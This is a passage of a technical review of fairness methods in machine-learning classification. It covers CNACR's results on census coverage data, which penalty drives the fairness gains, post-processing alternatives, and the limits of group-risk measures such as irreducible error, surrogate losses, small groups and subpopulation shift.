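| | CNACR | 0.665 | 0.0298 | 0.669 | 6.4% |
| | Covariance | 0.563 | 0.0424 | 0.667 | 7.6% |
| | Reductions | 0.530 | 0.0481 | 0.656 | 15.6% |

CNACR has the best EO-ratio and Gini coefficient in every state and for every choice of groups, with almost no change in average F1. Fair empirical risk minimisation is close to the SVM when the groups are the sexes. (The paper also reports ten-group results for it, without explaining how a two-group method handles ten.)

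The reductions approach improved fairness across the five racial groups in California, but not in Massachusetts. In California, it raised the EO-ratio from 0.737 to 0.776, and the test rejected equality in only 6 runs out of 100, compared with 21 for the SVM. In Massachusetts, the same classifiers had an EO-ratio of 0.688, below the SVM's 0.758, and the test rejected equality in 35 runs. Dentcheva and Tian conclude that the method had fitted its constraints too closely to California. With ten groups, each constraint rests on very few positive cases, and the method is both less fair and less accurate than the SVM.

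The average F1 conceals large differences between states. With sex as the attribute:

| State | SVM | CNACR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.627 | 0.651 | +2.4 |
| New York | 0.645 | 0.669 | +2.4 |
| Massachusetts | 0.689 | 0.710 | +2.2 |
| Illinois | 0.693 | 0.699 | +0.6 |
| Arizona | 0.660 | 0.662 | +0.2 |
| Florida | 0.678 | 0.654 | −2.4 |
| Georgia | 0.691 | 0.659 | −3.2 |
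| Texas | 0.674 | 0.638 | −3.7 |

The results for race and for the combined groups follow the same pattern. The loss of accuracy is therefore near zero only on average. For a classifier trained in California and used in Texas, the penalty would lower F1 by more than three points, while the covariance constraint would have no effect.

### Which penalty does the work

Dentcheva and Tian also varied one penalty strength at a time from 0 to 1, over 20 runs, and kept the other two at their usual values. On Adult, raising the group-level penalty strength $\kappa_{\text{mid}}$ from 0 to 1 increased the EO-ratio from 0.851 to 0.950 for sex and from 0.764 to 0.839 for race, and any loss of F1 was too small to distinguish from zero.

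On ACSPublicCoverage, $\kappa_{\text{mid}}$ has almost no effect on any fairness measure. The gain comes from the class-level penalty, which does not compare groups at all:

| Dataset and groups | Gini, $\kappa_{\text{out}}=0$ | Gini, $\kappa_{\text{out}}=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.0087 | 0.0060 |
| Adult, race | 0.0113 | 0.0054 |
| ACSPublicCoverage, sex | 0.0145 | 0.0076 |
| ACSPublicCoverage, race | 0.0311 | 0.0140 |

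On ACSPublicCoverage in California, CNACR's Gini coefficient for the sexes without the class-level penalty is about the same as the plain SVM's 0.0148. Dentcheva and Tian attribute the weak effect of $\kappa_{\text{mid}}$ to very similar coverage rates across groups. In California, these rates range only from 36.0% to 39.4% across the ten combinations of sex and race.

#### Rebalancing as an explanation

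A class-level penalty can improve these fairness measures without treating the groups any more alike. People with public coverage are the smaller class in California. If the SVM does worse on them, the outer layer gives them more weight, and the classifier predicts public coverage more often. True positive rates then rise in every group. The EO-ratio and the Gini coefficient both divide by those rates, so they can improve even if the gaps between groups stay the same.

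In a sample of 5,000 test cases of whom 1,900 have coverage, half of them men and half women, a classifier with a true positive rate of 40% for both sexes would have an average EO-ratio of about 0.956 and a Gini coefficient of about 0.011 because of chance differences in the sample. With a rate of 60%, the figures would be about 0.971 and 0.0075. These are close to the SVM's 0.951 and 0.0128 and CNACR's 0.967 and 0.0084, so a higher true positive rate might explain CNACR's better scores. This is a conjecture, because the paper does not report the true positive rates. But the chi-squared test rejects equality between the sexes for the SVM only 6.5% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected from a perfectly fair classifier, so there was little unfairness to remove. There is more room for a real improvement between races, since the SVM's rejection rate for race in California is 21%.

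The pattern across states fits the same explanation. When a classifier predicts coverage more often, it finds more of the people who have it but also wrongly includes more who don't, which tends to raise F1 where coverage is common and lower it where coverage is rare. According to Dentcheva and Tian, coverage is much more common in the five states where CNACR gained than in Florida, Georgia and Texas.

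On Adult, changing either $\kappa_{\text{out}}$ or $\kappa_{\text{mid}}$ made no significant difference to F1, so rebalancing by the outer layer does not explain the gain. CNACR's lead of about half a point over the SVM must come from something else, perhaps the inner penalty or some difference in how the two methods fit the same kind of classifier. Training CNACR with all three strengths at zero would help to settle this. For ACSPublicCoverage, the obvious control is an SVM that gives the classes equal weight, or one with its decision threshold lowered for everyone until it predicts coverage as often as CNACR does.

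### Post-processing as a rival

Changing thresholds after training is also the basis of a family of fairness methods that neither CNACR paper includes among its baselines. Xian and Zhao show that, under a technical condition, the most accurate classifier that meets a given constraint has a simple form. It adds an offset to the estimated risk of each possible decision and picks the decision with the lowest total:

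$$h(x)=\arg\min_y\Bigl(r(x,y)+\sum_k g(x,k)\,w(y,k)\Bigr).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the probability that decision $y$ is wrong for a person with features $x$, $g(x,k)$ is the probability that the person belongs to group $k$, and the offsets $w(y,k)$ come from the constraints' Lagrange multipliers divided by the size of each group. Suppose a lender estimates that an applicant has a 45% chance of repaying. Approval is wrong with probability 0.55 and refusal with probability 0.45, so the lender refuses. If the constraint gives approvals in the applicant's group an offset of −0.12, the total for approval drops to 0.43 and the lender approves. The multipliers can exceed 1, so this method can reach classifiers that the semideviation penalty rules out, including those that level down.

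The accuracy of post-processing depends on good probability estimates. Xian and Zhao prove that their bound on the loss of accuracy is more sensitive to errors in these estimates when the tolerance is small, which helps to explain why accuracy tends to fall steeply as post-processing approaches exact equality. They still report an advantage over existing methods, including some that change the training objective, when the fairness requirement is strict. They also cite a 2024 study by Cruz and Hardt in which post-processing gave better trade-offs on real data. Post-processing is therefore a stronger baseline than the training-time constraints CNACR has been compared with so far.

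Post-processing can also guarantee a bound on the fairness gap, which a penalty cannot. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) describes a method that adjusts the output of any trained classifier so that its gap on new data is at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guarantee holds for a finite training sample and requires no assumptions about the data's distribution. CNACR and HDRFC both aimed for an EO-ratio of 0.90 on Drug Consumption but averaged less on the test data.

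The guarantee reduces accuracy, especially when the classifier is not allowed to use group membership when making decisions, because it then has to infer the group from other features. Hou and Zhang find that a very strict constraint can leave such a classifier with no useful predictive power. CNACR needs group labels only during training, so the appropriate comparison is with group-blind post-processing.

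## When unequal group risk is a poor guide to unfairness

The semideviation objective gives extra weight to any group whose risk is above average, whatever the reason. Training may have given the group too little weight, but the group's outcomes may also be hard to predict, the loss function may measure mistakes poorly, or the sample may be too small to estimate the group's risk reliably. Group risks can also be equal even when the classifier treats people within each group very unevenly.

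### Error that no classifier can avoid

Half of a lender's applicants are salaried workers and half are seasonal workers. Whether a seasonal worker repays depends partly on next year's harvest, so even the best possible classifier has an error rate of 25% for seasonal workers, compared with 5% for salaried ones. The lowest achievable risk for group $s$ is its irreducible error, $R_s^*$. The rest of the group's risk, $R_s-R_s^*$, is its excess risk.

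| | Classifier X | Classifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried: error rate (excess) | 6% (1 point) | 9% (4 points) |
| Seasonal: error rate (excess) | 27% (2 points) | 25% (0 points) |
| Order-1 objective on raw risk, $\kappa=1$ | 0.2175 | **0.2100** |
| Order-1 objective on excess risk, $\kappa=1$ | **0.0175** | 0.0300 |

Seasonal workers have the higher raw risk under both classifiers, so they get 75% of the weight. Y therefore scores better on raw risk, although reducing their error by two points adds three points for salaried workers. X scores better on excess risk because its error is close to the minimum for both groups.

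Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error rate into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the irreducible error, bias comes from a type of model that cannot fit the group well, and variance comes from which cases happened to be in the training data. They prove that if noise differs between groups, equal error rates require either more information about people or more bias or variance than the best classifier has. Without more information, equalising error rates therefore means making worse predictions than necessary for some people.

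Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising the largest excess risk instead of the largest risk. In their example, the model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for everyone, under squared loss. Every outcome in group 1 is 0.1, while outcomes in group 2 are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Predicting 0.3 gives risks of 0.04 for group 1 and 0.29 for group 2, and predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the worst-group risk selects 0.6, which raises group 1's risk by 0.21 and lowers group 2's by only 0.03. Minimising the largest excess risk selects 0.3. The order-1 semideviation objective on raw risk at full strength also selects 0.3, with a value of 0.2275 against 0.2575 for 0.6, because it leaves a quarter of the weight on group 1.

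Choosing the classifier with the smallest largest excess risk can also mislead. In a second example from the same paper, slightly simplified, one classifier has group risks of 0.50 and 0.90 and another has 0.51 and 0.40. The lowest achievable risks are 0 and 0.40, so the largest excess is 0.50 for the first classifier and 0.51 for the second. This criterion therefore selects the first, although the second more than halves group 2's risk and raises group 1's by only 0.01. An order-1 penalty on excess risk selects the second, with a score of 0.38 against 0.50 for the first, because it also takes the average into account. For $\kappa$ up to 1 it also keeps the protection against levelling down, since raising a group's risk raises its excess by the same amount.

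#### Why excess risk is hard to estimate

Nobody observes $R_s^*$, and according to Chen and colleagues, no estimate of the noise is guaranteed to converge without assumptions about how the data are distributed. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes the usual workaround, which is to fit a separate model to each group and subtract the lowest loss it reaches on that group's data. But a flexible model may fit 50 training cases perfectly, in which case the estimated minimum is zero and the excess equals the raw risk. If the loss is measured on fresh data instead, the estimate is too high, because a model trained on few cases does badly on new ones. Subtracting it then hides errors that better training could remove.

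Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, estimate each group's minimum loss by nested cross-validation. They choose a model for each group on one part of its data, measure its loss on another, and subtract a margin for sampling error to avoid hiding a group's excess loss. In heart-disease data from four hospitals, this margin lowered the estimate for a Swiss hospital with 123 patients from 0.237 to 0.027. When they gave each hospital a separate set of features, their method had a worst-group excess loss of 0.219, higher than the 0.178 to 0.201 of the alternatives. In a much larger American health survey, with features divided so that the groups differed in predictability, their method had the lowest excess loss, 0.278 against 0.299 to 0.373. Both comparisons measure excess loss against minimums estimated this way.

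Excess risk also understates mistakes in the group with more wrongly recorded labels. If a share $e$ of a group's yes-or-no labels is flipped at random, a true error rate of $t$ is measured as $e+(1-2e)t$. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a classifier with a true error rate of 4% has a measured rate of 27%, only two points above the 25% that a perfect classifier would have.

The strongest reason to keep looking at raw risk is that irreducible error depends on what the institution chooses to measure. Konti and colleagues prove that recording additional tests never raises the best achievable loss, provided the model can ignore them. Two groups of patients from the same population can therefore have different minimum losses because doctors ordered different tests. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that random errors in recording a feature can also create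 a gap in loss between groups. These errors flatten the fitted relationship and pull predictions towards the overall average, which does most harm to a group far from that average.

A lender who keeps poor records on seasonal workers raises their irreducible error, and a penalty on excess risk would not count the resulting gap. Chen and colleagues recommend finding clusters of people where error rates differ most between groups, then measuring more about the people in them. Comparing people with similar features doesn't show who is at fault. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), if the features nearly determine which group a person belongs to, differences in features are enough to explain any gap in the best classifier's performance, however the data were produced.

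### Losses that do not match mistakes

Two groups can have equal average hinge loss but different numbers of mistakes, like the two pairs of cases in the first section. The margin of a case is $y\,f(x)$, which is positive when the classifier is right.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | 100 cases at 0.5 | 75 cases at 1, 25 at −1 |
| Error rate | 0% | 25% |
| Average hinge loss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
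| Average hinge loss after doubling every score | 0 | 0.75 |

The penalty is zero for the original scores, although the classifier makes all of its mistakes in group 2. Doubling every score changes no decision but creates a gap of 0.75 in hinge loss between the groups, so the measured spread depends partly on the scale of the scores.

Konti and colleagues' results on EMBED, a collection of breast-exam records, show how far loss and accuracy can diverge. The task is to sort exams into four levels of breast density, and the groups differ in which imaging views they have. Separate models for each group had a worst-group cross-entropy of 1.287 and accuracy of 41.4%. A single model that gives rare groups more weight had a much worse worst-group cross-entropy, 3.685, but a higher worst-group accuracy, 64.5%. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it.

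For $\kappa$ up to 1, a low value of the objective on hinge losses guarantees a value at least as low on error rates, which partly justifies using a surrogate loss. This holds because hinge loss is never below the error rate and the objective is monotone over that range. In the table, at order 1 and full strength with groups of equal size, the objective is 0.50 on hinge losses and 0.1875 on error rates. A small gap in hinge loss between groups gives no such guarantee about mistakes.

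Two groups can have equal error rates but different kinds of mistake, as in the first section's loan table. Unequal error rates can be just as misleading. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, so equalised odds holds exactly. If half of group A and a fifth of group B are truly positive, the error rates are 20% and 14%, and a penalty on group risk would discourage this classifier even though it is fair by that definition.

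Comparing groups within each class, as CNACR and FairDRO do, solves both problems but cannot satisfy every definition of fairness. Chen and colleagues cite Chouldechova's result that when the share of positive cases differs between groups, an imperfect classifier cannot meet several error-based criteria and also be calibrated in every group. Calibration means, for example, that 70% of the people given a 70% score turn out positive.

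### Small groups

Take ten groups of 50 people, each with a true error rate of 20%. The measured rate in one group has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{50}}\approx 0.057,$$

or 5.7 percentage points. Each group has about a 6% chance of showing an error rate of 30% or more, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 47%. On average, the highest and lowest measured rates are about 17 points apart, and the order-1 semideviation is about 0.021 when it should be zero. Comparing true positive rates makes this worse. If 15 of the 50 people are truly positive, a true positive rate of 80% has a standard error of about 10 points.

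The slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* point to two consequences. A team that mistakes the inflated spread for the true one may give up accuracy to fix a gap that doesn't exist. The spread across many small groups also can't be compared with the spread across a few large ones, because the two are inflated by different amounts.

#### Testing many groups

*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) calculates how large a random sample an auditor needs to tell a classifier with no gaps from one in which some group's rate differs from the average by at least $\epsilon$. With $G$ equally large groups, the sample size grows in proportion to $G/\epsilon^2$. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, and each further attribute doubles the number.

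They therefore test the CVaR of the gaps instead of the largest gap, without estimating any single group's error rate. If an auditor draws two people from the same group, the chance that the classifier is wrong about both is the square of that group's error rate. Averaging over such pairs and subtracting the square of the overall rate gives the variance of the group rates, which sets an upper limit on the CVaR. With $G$ groups, a random sample of $n$ people contains roughly $n^2/2G$ pairs from the same group, so pairs start to appear once $n$ is around $\sqrt G$. The required sample therefore grows no faster than $\sqrt G$. If the auditor can choose which groups to sample, it need not grow with $G$.

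The saving comes from solving an easier problem. If one of 1,024 groups has an error rate 30 percentage points above the others, the CVaR over the worst quarter of groups is only about 0.0015, and the test will probably miss the gap.

#### From the training sample to the population

Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, bound how much worse a score across groups can be in the population than in the sample. Their bound covers CVaR and related measures in which no group's weight can exceed $1/\beta$ times its original value. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

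$$\text{true score}\le\text{measured score}+\sqrt{\sum_s\pi_s\,\frac{C+\ln(2n\sqrt{m_s}/\delta)}{2\beta\,m_s}} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of groups, $m_s$ the number of people sampled from group $s$, and $C$ a measure of how far training has moved the classifier from a starting point fixed in advance. Atbir and colleagues don't discuss the upper semideviation, but the step that handles the weights uses only the cap. Their argument should therefore also cover order 1 with $\beta=0.5$, since no weight can more than double.

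With ten groups of 50, $\beta=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the added margin is 40 percentage points even if $C$ is zero. With 5,000 people in each group, it is 4.5 points. If $\pi_s$ is each group's share of the sample, a single small group hardly loosens the bound, but only because it has little weight in the score. With equal weights, a small group loosens the bound more.

One remedy is to pool information across groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates performance in all groups jointly and reports reliable estimates for some groups with fewer than 25 observations. Pooling is likely to work least well when a problem affects one combination of attributes but not similar combinations.

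Some of the gap for a small group is usually real, though. A classifier trained on few members of a group tends to make more mistakes on it, which is the variance in Chen and colleagues' decomposition. They find that group error rates fall with sample size roughly as $an^{-b}+c$, where $c$ combines noise and bias. If a group's error rate is $n^{-1/2}+0.10$, increasing its training cases from 100 to 2,500 cuts the rate from 20% to 12%. More data would also make the remaining gap easier to measure, whereas a penalty can only give more weight to the 100 people already in the sample.

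### Treatment inside a group

Averages by group reveal nothing about how evenly a classifier treats the members of each group. Dentcheva and Tian measure this with a method that Speicher and colleagues proposed in 2018. Each person gets a benefit $b_i$, which is 0 for a wrongful refusal, 1 for a correct decision and 2 for a wrongful approval. The generalised entropy index of order 2 then measures how unequal the benefits are:

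$$I=\frac12\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i\frac{b_i^2}{\bar b^{\,2}}-1\Bigr)=I_{\text{between}}+I_{\text{within}},\qquad I_{\text{within}}=\sum_s\frac{n_s}{n}\Bigl(\frac{\bar b_s}{\bar b}\Bigr)^2I_s .$$

Replacing everyone's benefit with their group's average $\bar b_s$ gives the between-group part. The within-group part combines the index $I_s$ of each group.

In the loan table, the average benefit is 1.10 in group A and 0.90 in group B. Total inequality is 0.100, of which only 0.005 is between the groups. Suppose another classifier makes ten wrongful refusals and ten wrongful approvals in each group. Equalised odds holds, and the between-group part is zero. The overall number of each kind of mistake is unchanged and total inequality is still 0.100, so the within-group part has risen from 0.095 to 0.100.

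Compared with a plain SVM, CNACR lowered the within-group part by 2.6% to 5.6% on Adult and by 10% to 11% on ACSPublicCoverage. Every constraint-based method raised it. Most of the increases were slight, and the largest was about 8%, from the reductions approach with an equalised-odds constraint on Adult. Dentcheva and Tian conclude that CNACR improves group fairness without making treatment within groups less even.

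A small rise in the index may only reflect inequality moving from between the groups to within them, as in the loan example. The index also depends heavily on which mistakes a classifier makes. With 20% wrongful refusals and 10% wrongful approvals, it is 0.179 for the population as a whole. With the percentages swapped, it is 0.120, although the error rate is the same. CNACR's class-level penalty may have shifted mistakes toward wrongful refusals, particularly on ACSPublicCoverage. Separate figures for the two kinds of mistake would show whether it did.

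### When the mix of groups changes

One can also judge a fairness measure by accuracy alone, on a population with different group shares from the training data. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, derive when equalising risk helps. Suppose ordinary training gives risks of $R_1$ for the majority and a higher $R_0$ for the minority, while requiring equal risks gives both groups $r$. If each group's risk carries over to the new population, equalising lowers the average risk there exactly when the majority's share is below

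$$\frac{R_0-r}{R_0-R_1}.$$

Take the three classifiers from the previous section's example with a smooth trade-off, which were trained on a 90/10 split. The threshold is a majority share of about 82%, and their average risks in three new populations would be:

| Minority share in the new population | Ordinary training | Order-1 penalty | Equal risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.117** | 0.121 | 0.129 |
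| 20% | 0.131 | **0.128** | 0.129 |
| 50% | 0.174 | 0.148 | **0.129** |

The penalty starts to help at a minority share of about 15%, lower than for full equality, and remains the best of the three up to about 22%.

Maity and colleagues tested the idea on COMPAS with four groups defined by sex and race, comparing a strict equalised-odds constraint with a loose one. The strict constraint was less accurate on the original test data (66.0% against 66.8%) but more accurate when they rebalanced the data so that the groups were equally represented (65.2% against 63.4%).

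They also prove the stronger result that requiring equal group risks recovers the best classifier for the new population, however skewed the training mix, if that classifier itself has equal group risks and the set of achievable risks is convex. When risks are compared within classes, as in equalised odds, the result still holds if each class also has the same overall share in both populations. As in the threshold result, risks within the compared groups must stay the same in the new population, which is doubtful for a move such as the one from California to Texas.

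The requirement that the best classifier have equal group risks fails when the groups have unequal irreducible error. The best classifier has an error rate of 5% for the salaried workers and 25% for the seasonal workers, so the only way to equalise the rates is to raise the salaried workers' rate to at least 25%. That increases the average error rate in every population that includes salaried workers.
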